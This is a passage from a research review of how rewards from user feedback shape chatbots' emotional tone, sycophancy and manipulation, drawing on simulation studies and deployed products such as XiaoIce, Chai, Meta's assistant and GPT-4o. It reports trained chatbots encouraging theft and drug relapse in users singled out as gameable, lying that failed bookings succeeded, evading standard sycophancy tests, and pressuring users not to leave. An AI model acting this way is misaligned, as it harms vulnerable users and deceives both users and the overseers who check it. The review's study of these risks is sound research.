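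Still, the training made the chatbots more polite, cheerful and supportive, which the researchers had not planned. After noticing the change, they wrote lists of phrases to measure it. The chatbot rewarded for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, presumably because kind remarks made people laugh more reliably than its jokes did.

Counts of phrases from these lists don't account for what the user has just written, so they measure something like the intercept *a* in the line *m* = *a* + *b*·*u*. The "supportive" list also mixes soothing ("You'll be okay"), something closer to matching ("I'm in the same boat"), and endorsement ("you're right"). The published examples look most like uniform positivity. For example, when a user typed "hey, what's up?", one chatbot replied that it was glad to see the user and "so happy that you're not alone".

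In another test, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for positive sentiment in its own replies. Users then wrote more positively, which suggests that *c*, the strength with which a user's tone follows the chatbot's, is above zero, at least for what people type. Of eight chatbots each trained on a single reward, this one drew the most positive reactions but received the lowest average quality rating, 1.90 out of 7, so a developer who scored replies by the mood of the next message would have picked the lowest-rated chatbot.

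### Thumbs-ups from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a much more capable chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from other language models playing the part of users. They were interested in *gameable* users, people whom a chatbot can harm in ways that lead them to give it positive feedback. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation.

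| Environment | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A harmful habit or impulse, and a wish for approval | To encourage it |
| Action-advice | Doubts about trying something risky | To play down the risks |
| Booking-assistance | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to put the user off the trip |
| Political-questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | To agree, however extreme the view |

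In each round of training, the current chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the simulated user rated each of its replies from 1 to 10. Language models are bad at imitating people who vote only occasionally, so the researchers converted the ratings into votes. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, which gives 10 of each from 160 conversations. They then trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad rather than pairs of replies to compare. The next round started with the newly trained chatbot.

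In therapy-talk, the researchers wrote the preference for harmful replies into the simulation. In the overspending scenario, for example, they told the model playing a gameable user that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The researchers therefore assumed that some users reward such replies and tested only how training on that reward affects the chatbot. The 12 scenarios also included anger, violence, gambling, substance abuse, theft and social isolation.

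Before training, almost none of the chatbot's replies to these users were problematic. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, wanted to hear that it was all right to take medication from her pharmacy and sell it for money to gamble with. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a loan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

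It's a little surprising that training got this far, because the chatbot had been through safety training and, as the analysis by Shapira and colleagues implies, a single round of optimisation can't spread a behaviour that the chatbot never shows. Repeated rounds can produce it gradually. A slightly more indulgent reply than usual gets a thumbs-up, the next version is a little more indulgent on average, and its most indulgent replies go further than anything the first version would have written. Selection continues in every round because the top sixteenth of replies always counts as a success, even if the simulated users disliked them all.

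Williams and colleagues had a language model judge how harmful each reply was and how strongly it encouraged the behaviour. These ratings measured what this report calls endorsement and active encouragement, but not whether a reply to an angry user was itself angry.

### Rewarding a chatbot for the risks its users take

Users in therapy-talk already want to do something harmful. In action-advice they are undecided, so the chatbot can gain by making an impulse stronger, which is closer to amplification. This environment is also a test of whether a chatbot will push people to take risks. The scenarios included gambling, extreme sports, smoking, impulsive decisions and skipping medication. Each conversation had five steps:

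1. The user asks, for instance, whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax after work.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. A language model estimates how likely the user now is to try it, and the simulation decides at random, using that estimate.
4. The user comes back, reports the decision and how it felt, and the chatbot replies again.
5. The simulated user's ratings of the two replies, averaged, become the reward.

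The simulated user is emotional and rates replies by how she feels. She always enjoys the risky thing if she tries it, so her second rating tends to be higher when she has. The first reply can therefore earn reward by changing what she does before the second rating.

This can outweigh what she thinks of the advice. In an invented example, she rates a cautious first reply 7 out of 10 and an encouraging one 6. She plays bingo with probability 0.3 after the cautious reply and 0.8 after the encouraging one. She rates the second reply 9 if she has played and 5 if she hasn't, so her expected second rating is 6.2 with the cautious approach and 8.2 with the encouraging one. Across both replies, the cautious approach averages 6.6 and the encouraging one 7.1, so training would favour the advice she liked less.

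In the experiment, the chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, and the share of simulated users who took the risk rose greatly. Williams and colleagues could measure this increase directly because the simulation recorded each decision. But a language model generated those decisions by predicting how a person would respond to advice, so the result doesn't show how easily real people would be swayed.

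As the researchers acknowledge, the least realistic part of the design is the assumption that harmful choices feel good. Some do at first, however. A first evening of gambling may be fun, and the losses may come long after the user has rated the conversation. If the simulated users had lost money before they voted, the same training might have taught the chatbot to be careful. Anthropic's data on Claude support this possibility, since users voted less favourably once they regretted what they had done.

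### Singling out two users in a hundred

Most people with a drug problem probably don't want a chatbot to recommend more drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population. Most simulated users rewarded good advice, while a "gameable" minority rewarded encouragement. The chatbot saw background notes on each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

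When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The reward favours this split because a chatbot that treated everyone alike would lose approval from one group or the other. In a related test, the researchers trained a chatbot with 10% gameable users, then showed it the same message with two different descriptions of the man who sent it. He had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted at work and was thinking about taking some more. The chatbot told him he needed a small dose when the researchers described him as dependent on its guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

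The notes about gullibility may seem to make gameable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with gameable users making up half the population. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the notes about gullibility, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained chatbot more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

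These results matter for emotional mirroring because a user's mood is usually a clearer cue than a favourite colour. If people in distress rewarded gloomy replies and everyone else rewarded cheerful ones, a chatbot could learn to treat the two groups differently, and the difference would barely show in averages. Suppose its tone amplified the moods of 2% of users (slope *b* = 1.2) and damped everyone else's (*b* = 0.3). The average slope would be 0.02 × 1.2 + 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.32, so the chatbot would appear to damp users' moods.

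Standard safety tests had the same weakness. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The scores often hardly changed, even for models trained only with gameable users. For therapy-talk with 2% gameable users, there was no difference from the original model. The sycophancy tests contain quiz questions to which the user suggests an answer, and requests for feedback on arguments, poems or mathematical solutions that the user claims to like or to have written. In the toxicity test, the model finishes incomplete sentences. None of these tests would expose a chatbot that misbehaves only with dependent people who are about to relapse, because none of them includes such people. The researchers also tried two kinds of safeguard during training, with mixed results.

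When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Its reasoning about the man who was off methamphetamine included the aim to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This may not reflect a strategy for retaining users, because the instructions had repeatedly pressed the model for deeper motives, and the reasoning a model writes may not be what produces its reply.

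### How much depends on the simulation

An obvious objection to these experiments is that language models, rather than real people, gave all the feedback. The models followed instructions that, in therapy-talk, nearly stated the result. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices always felt good.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Since 2% of users were enough, they argue, their concern applies if even a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful replies. They expect this because people like to have their views confirmed, vote before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the chatbot does, and because a few may want to corrupt it. They also cite a lower-stakes experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on the approval of real people taught models to mislead them. A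 test with real users in a therapy setting would be expensive and probably unethical.

The argument about minorities is persuasive, but real feedback is noisier than the simulation's. In the simulation, a chatbot gets a finely graded rating for every reply, and a gameable user always wants the same thing. A real gambler might want permission to gamble one day and be grateful to anyone who stops him the next. Real votes are also scarce. If users rate 2% of conversations, as in Google's data, and 2% of users are gameable, a million conversations yield about 400 votes from gameable users, spread over every subject they talk about. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still learn from that, but a small one might not.

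The simulated thumbs ratings were also the only reward. Helpfulness and safety rewards like Meta's would discourage replies like the one to the pharmacist. They might do less to discourage a mild reply that sides with a user about her sister, since a safety reward is unlikely to penalise it.

Developers may themselves train language models on feedback from simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds this approach promising. Developers must then decide what the simulated user likes, and an instruction such as "the user wants to feel understood" could unintentionally reward endorsement.

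### What changes when a chatbot becomes warmer

A chatbot could become more agreeable without being rewarded for agreement if users reward warmth and becoming warmer also makes it agree more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making models warmer also makes them agree more. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on examples of warm replies, without using user feedback.

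The examples came from real conversations with ChatGPT. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 replies as though the user's closest and most supportive friend had written them. The researchers told it to acknowledge and validate feelings, offer comfort and write informally, but to leave the facts unchanged. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. To some questions they added a sentence about the user's feelings, a wrong answer that the user believed, or both.

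The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were.

| What the message contains | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

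The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But sadness had a clear effect, and anger and happiness had no comparable effect. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Anger did not affect the warm models in the same way as sadness, which suggests that they weren't just responding more strongly to every emotion. The pattern looks more like the reluctance many people feel to contradict someone who is already unhappy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to link warmth with avoiding disagreement from human writing, where the two often go together. In the 2025 version, they also mention that RLHF may have strengthened this link if raters prefer warmth to accuracy. The experiment can't separate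 these explanations.

The researchers checked whether warmth was responsible for the higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies had error rates ranging from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also raised error rates, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

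But the cold models may not be an ideal control, because rewriting replies to be direct could itself improve accuracy and hide damage from the fine-tuning. With unrewritten chats as the control, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* attributed much of the decline to the training data rather than to warmth. The two studies used different data and tests, so neither result rules out the other, but warmth may reduce accuracy by less than 7 points. General damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the extra errors with sad users as well, since it should affect every question about equally.

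These questions had right answers, unlike most questions users ask about their families. Ibrahim and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem by using factual questions. That seems plausible, although agreeing with users is also more often correct, or at least harmless, on personal questions.

### Larger models and longer conversations

These problems also occur in larger models. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harmful behaviour after training three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Warmth training raised error rates in every model that Ibrahim and colleagues tried, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these. They may be better at recognising harmful replies, but they may also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear.

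There is less evidence on longer conversations. In theory, changing a user's mood can bring a chatbot more reward when the reward covers many turns. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to 10 turns and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns, which they attributed to unstable training. Their method added up the feedback over a whole conversation and then marked all the chatbot's replies in it as good or all as bad, which makes it hard to learn which replies affected the feedback. The researchers expect better methods for multi-turn training to make manipulation more effective.

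A second turn did help the chatbot identify gameable users who were hard to recognise from their opening message. It struggled to tell them apart in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones. The chatbot can use its first reply to test how the user responds, much as the recommender simulated by Kasirzadeh and Evans spent the start of each session identifying the user's leaning. In an emotional conversation, a chatbot might offer mild sympathy, see whether the user calms down or complains more, and adjust its next reply. Good listeners do this too, so whether it helps or harms depends on the goal of the adjustment.

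### Measuring tone against the user's message

The experiments differ in whether they measured the emotional tone of replies or only their content.

| Experiment | Emotional tone | Agreement or encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 and 2020 | Yes: sentiment, and counts of cheerful, polite and supportive phrases | Only through phrases such as "you're right" |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Yes: encouragement, harm, political agreement and risky decisions |
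| Ibrahim and colleagues | Partly: the warmth of the language | Yes: agreement with false beliefs |

Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by comparing how likely a reply would be after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". Both a gentle reply and one that is furious on the user's behalf could score as warm on this measure. A test of mirroring needs to vary the user's stated emotion and measure how the tone of the replies changes. They varied the emotion but measured errors instead of tone.

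The other half would not be hard to add, because Williams and colleagues have published their code and their scenarios already include anger and violence. Researchers could write each user's message at several levels of intensity, collect replies before and after training, and fit the slope *b* separately for pleasant and unpleasant messages. They could then use the rubric from Chi and colleagues to identify replies that introduce a grievance the user had not mentioned.

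## Live products trained or selected on user signals

Companies can train or select a chatbot on real users' reactions and then release it to the public, an experiment that simulations only approximate. Published cases show that user signals do change a chatbot's emotional style, but the direction depends on the signal. Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, became more cheerful and quicker to say goodbye. A reward for continued conversation would favour replies that keep people from leaving, including some that make them angry. Only OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o clearly led a chatbot to mirror and amplify users' emotions, and OpenAI changed too many things at once to show that users' votes were the cause.

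### Turns per session at XiaoIce

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl, and by July 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that the developers measured success mainly by the average number of turns in a session. The average rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth, in 2016, and then stayed there. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's user study.

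The developers averaged over one to six months of conversations because a chatbot can lengthen the current session with empty questions that discourage people from coming back. Even a six-month average can miss some of this damage, because a user who leaves for good has no more sessions and drops out of the average instead of lowering it. The team also tracked the number of active users, which reflects such losses.

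XiaoIce's developers kept components that did well in A/B tests, and they trained a ranking model on replies that human judges had scored from 0 to 2. A score of 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, 1 that it would help keep it going, and 2 that it was empathetic, fitted the persona and would drive the conversation forward. The judges were therefore predicting whether users would keep talking, though the developers did not train XiaoIce directly on session length. Several of the published examples are replies to an unhappy user.

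| User's message | Reply scored 1 | Reply scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel so stupid." | "Learn more and improve yourself." | "That is what lots of smart people say about themselves." |
| "I did not pass the exam." | "Don't worry, try it next time." | "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass." |
| "I have a pain in my stomach." | "Have you been drinking hot water?" | "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself." |

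The top-scoring replies are jokes, reframings or distractions, and none matches the user's gloom. These are a few examples chosen for a paper, but they suggest that people trying to predict what keeps a conversation going don't automatically choose mirroring.

XiaoIce's positive tone was also partly designed. A module labelled the emotion in each message, and hand-written rules then chose an emotion for the reply. In the published example, the user is sad and nervous, then neutral, while the rules set XiaoIce's sentiment to "happy". Extremely negative messages could trigger a separate comforting skill, which had run in more than 50 million sessions.

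When the team tested this module on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, turns per session did not change significantly. The number of active users grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but Zhou and colleagues give no figure for a comparison group, so the growth may have had other causes. Another component, which changed the subject when the user seemed bored, added half a turn to the average, and one that commented on users' pictures doubled the length of conversations containing images. Given these results, a developer who cared only about turns would have had more reason to work on changing the subject than on emotional fit.

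XiaoIce sometimes matched a user's experience. When a man wrote that a woman had turned him down, it invented a similar rejection, saying someone had refused it that day too, then lifted the mood by calling him smart, cute and handsome. XiaoIce took about 70% of its replies from its own past conversations, after filtering them for empathy and persona, so a pattern that passed the filter could keep reappearing.

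Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether users felt better or worse afterwards, but they saw a conflict between the target and users' health. The longest text conversation they found ran for more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns, and they set a 30-minute limit on sessions to make users take breaks.

### Longer conversations and returning users at Chai

Chai Research used engagement more directly. Its reward model learned from the company's logs to predict how a user would respond to a reply, and the app showed the highest-scoring of four drafts. Irvine and colleagues report that this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%, but in the 30-day experiment that produced the retention gain, conversations grew by only 16.8%.

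That experiment compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one. Each group consisted of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In this experiment, session length and retention favoured different replies. Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest sessions, but avoiding rejected replies raised retention about twice as much while barely lengthening sessions. The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A company that used session length to predict retention would still have chosen the reward model with the smaller gain in retention.

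The effect per reply was small. If users were equally likely to quit after every turn, a 23.6% increase in conversation length would correspond to a drop in that chance from, for example, 10% to 8.1%. Many things other than emotional tone could cause such a change. For example, conversations became 3% shorter when Chai added a one-second delay to each reply.

Much of the gain may have come from screening out bad replies. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and it probably wrote many incoherent or out-of-character replies. Chai's star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the ones people loved. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, whereas one that predicted four-star ratings lengthened them by a statistically insignificant 1.2%.

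Irvine and colleagues did not measure emotional tone, so these results are not evidence for or against the claim that Chai's rewards taught mirroring. Chai released its anonymised conversations with labels, including whether users kept talking and whether they asked for a different reply. A researcher could score the emotion in each message and reply, and check whether users were more likely to continue after a reply that matched their mood.

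### Replies that keep people from leaving

A reward for continued conversation could have its clearest effect when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified those that used emotional pressure to delay the exit.

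Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included claiming to need the user, hinting that there was something left to tell them, and role-playing physical restraint.

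To test whether these tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly assigned reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, though the neutral reply was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
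|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 1.59 | 74 |
| Protest at not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic increased the number of messages, so a reward for continued conversation would favour all of them over a polite farewell. The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after the chatbot's reply, then estimated how much of the increase each feeling accounted for. Anger explained part of the increase for all five tactics, and curiosity explained part of it for the hint. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase.

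Participants who replied angrily often objected to the chatbot's messages, for example by asking whether it was threatening them. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% replied politely, and some of these participants reassured the chatbot. A developer who counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

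These experiments connect a chatbot's reply, the user's own emotion and the user signal more directly than the other product evidence does. They don't show mirroring, because the participants were only saying goodbye and the chatbot introduced the emotion. If users keep talking when they are angry, a chatbot rewarded for continued conversation can earn that reward by making a calm user angry. The estimates for particular feelings are less certain than the effect on messages, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

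Rewarding retention might discourage the more possessive tactics, since people who read the needy and coercive replies were much more inclined to abandon the app. It would probably not discourage the hint, which kept people talking longest and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship. But people who imagine using an app may predict their own behaviour badly, and none of the experiments followed users for weeks.

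It is also unclear whether developers trained this behaviour into the apps, wrote it into their instructions or produced it by accident, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a character may be possessive because its creator wrote it that way. Chai had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps. Its methods may have changed by 2025, but the result is a reason not to infer an app's training from its behaviour.

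### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives the best evidence on what a deployed assistant learns from a user signal, because Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
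| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

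Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Under the formula for side-by-side choices, raters would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time after a fall of 0.07 points, and about 56% of the time after a fall of 0.25. The more heavily trained version was therefore noticeably less helpful, but still useful.

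The most visible change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new versions' replies as more positive, and the researchers saw more cheerful wording and more exclamation marks. Replies did not get noticeably longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are likely to bring emotions to the conversation.

The new versions also learned to end conversations. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one chat, a user greeted the assistant partway through, and it replied that it had been nice talking and wished her a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes answered a string of meaningless messages with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart.

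This exploit contributed little to the result, however. If an extra 2.1% of replies contained "bye" and earned hearts at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone, though farewells that avoid the word "bye" may have helped.

The training seems to have pushed replies towards uniform positivity more than towards mirroring. Average tone rose, which suggests a higher intercept *a* in the line *m* = *a* + *b*·*u*. Han and colleagues did not compare replies to happy and unhappy messages, so the effect on the slope *b* is unknown.

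In one published example, the user is unhappy. The original version sympathised, offered to listen and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The version trained on hearts began with almost the same words but ended by saying that hard times pass and offering a list of resources. This is closer to soothing than to mirroring or misplaced cheer, although it encourages the user less to keep talking. In another high-scoring reply, the assistant used street slang to tell someone involved in "the thug life" that he could choose a different path. If the user had used the same slang, the reply matched his style but not his mood.

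Hearts and session length would therefore teach almost opposite behaviour at the end of a conversation. A chatbot rewarded with hearts says a warm goodbye, sometimes too early, whereas one rewarded for further messages has an incentive to delay the goodbye with phrases like "before you go". Fewer follow-up questions might protect someone who would otherwise spend the night going over the same grievance, but they might also make a person who had just begun to open up feel dismissed. Han and colleagues did not measure users' emotions, so we can't tell which happened more often.

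Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once each version reached users. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using this score to help decide which versions to release, but only in combination with other checks, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

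OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". That description includes endorsement and encouragement of risk as well as what this report calls amplification. OpenAI gave no figures for how often each behavior occurred or how much more common it was than in the previous version. It's unclear whether "fueling anger" describes the chatbot's wording or a change in how users felt.

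The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to OpenAI, these votes can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the model's sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things, and OpenAI believes the changes may have caused the problem together. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

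Under OpenAI's explanation, votes may have rewarded sycophancy directly, and the new rewards may also have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Weakening the main signal can increase sycophancy even if the new signal doesn't reward it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20% of a model's draft replies are sycophantic and the main reward scores them 0.4 below the others. With the penalty weight β at 0.25, training on that reward alone cuts their share to about 5%. If the developer gives half the weight to a new signal that scores sycophantic and other replies equally, the disadvantage shrinks to 0.2 and the share is about 10%. If the new signal scores sycophantic replies 0.6 higher, their combined score is 0.1 above the others' and their share reaches about 27%.

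Sycophancy can therefore double after a company adds a reward, even if users do not prefer it. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without the votes while keeping everything else the same, as Meta did with hearts. Testing every combination of just the three named changes would take eight versions. OpenAI tested its changes individually, and each looked beneficial, but its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance at the time, but had not yet added that work to the checks.

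The timing also makes it hard to blame the April votes for everything. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March, before the April update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

User signals affected the release decision as well as the training. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but that it released the model because the users in its A/B test seemed to like it. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled when the tests showed that users kept coming back. The reporters interviewed more than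 40 current and former employees.

If that account is right, return visits were higher with the sycophantic model, even though retention should in theory reflect a user's considered judgement better than other signals do. OpenAI has not published the size of the difference. A test can't detect regret that sets in after it ends, so these results don't rule out a benefit from measuring retention over several months.

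The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the investigation found that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent. These claims are easier to reconcile if the pressure to increase interaction came mainly through OpenAI's choice of which versions to release.

The reporters also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, we can't determine from these cases how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway, or whether the reward from votes made a crisis more likely.

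The reward based on user votes probably contributed to the April update's behaviour. OpenAI, which had access to the training details, named it as a likely cause, and laboratory experiments show that such a reward can have this effect. How much it contributed is unknown. The episode is stronger evidence about selecting models on user signals, because both accounts agree that favourable results from users outweighed the doubts of staff who had talked with the model.

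### What developers disclose about their signals

OpenAI named the new signal in its May 2025 statement but did not give its weight. Han and colleagues published their weights, their results and examples of what went wrong, so outsiders can say much more about heart reactions at Meta than about votes at OpenAI.

In 2026, the Meta team behind the AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp reported that it uses user signals more cautiously, to help rank draft replies but not in reinforcement learning. This reduces the signals' influence on the chatbot but doesn't remove it, since the next version still learns from the top-ranked drafts. Anthropic's 2026 study of votes on Claude conversations shows what users approve of, but not how much those votes count in training.

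Neither OpenAI's statement nor Meta's paper on hearts breaks down the tone of replies by the user's mood, although a test as large as Meta's would allow it. If 5% of a million prompts per version came from distressed users, each version would have answered 50,000 of them, more than enough to compare how the versions' tone changes with the user's mood. Distressed users' approval would be much harder to study. At one heart per thousand replies, those 50,000 answers would earn about 50 hearts, and a 28% increase would add only 14, which could easily be chance.

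## Conversation records and user studies: whether emotions escalate

Companies have published little about how their chatbots' tone changes with the user's mood, so much of the evidence comes from screenshots, donated chat logs and paid volunteers. This evidence suggests that companion chatbots follow their users' emotions, though much less than one for one. In ordinary emotional conversations with Claude, users sound slightly happier at the end than at the start. A small number of people have developed delusions over weeks of chatting, and their logs are full of encouragement from the chatbot. None of these studies shows that a reward based on user signals caused these emotional changes.

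### How closely companion chatbots follow a user's mood

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of mirroring. It uses screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, showing their chats on Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. The researchers extracted more than 30,000 conversations, with 216,345 turns in all, and used a classifier to score every turn from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. They then estimated a slope, *b*, for each emotion separately, which measures how much the chatbot's score rose with the user's score just before it.

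| Emotion | Slope | Chatbot's average compared with the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.33 | Higher |
| Love | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.19 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.17 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.12 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.11 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.09 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.07 | No clear difference |

Every slope is above zero, so these chatbots were not uniformly cheerful. But when a user's anger score rose by 0.6, the reply's anger score rose by only about 0.07, compared with 0.20 for an equal rise in joy. Classifier errors make the slopes look flatter than they are, but even if half the variation in users' scores were noise, the true slope for anger would be about 0.23, so the replies would still damp anger more than match it.

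Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots also amplify emotions. In each conversation, they looked at the first user message that scored above 0.5 for some emotion, and found that the chatbot's next reply scored higher on that emotion than the chatbots' overall average. This shows that the chatbot reacted to the emotion, but not that it expressed it more strongly than the user did. Suppose a user's message scores 0.8 for anger, the chatbots' average is 0.05 and the reply scores 0.15. The reply would count as a rise even though it is far less angry than the message.

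The scores also measure how confident the classifier is that an emotion is present, not how intense the emotion is. An irritated message and a furious reply could both score 0.9, so the scores can't show whether replies were more intense than the messages they answered. Some of the published examples suggest that they sometimes were. In one, a user swore at a chatbot, which screamed in rage and replied in capital letters.

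Such examples may be common in the data because people post them for fun. Humour and entertainment was the largest theme in the comments under conversations with harmful content. The typical screenshot also shows only five turns, too few to see an emotion build up. For seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to pass 0.5, which is consistent with the chatbots mostly reacting.

The chatbots were less restrained about content than about tone. Chu and colleagues used a language model to classify replies to violent or sexual messages, and it labeled roughly 60–70% as playing along and under 10% as refusing or deflecting. These percentages are rough, because the model agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time. Much of this was role-play, where the user had asked the chatbot to play along.

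### Users' tone in ordinary conversations

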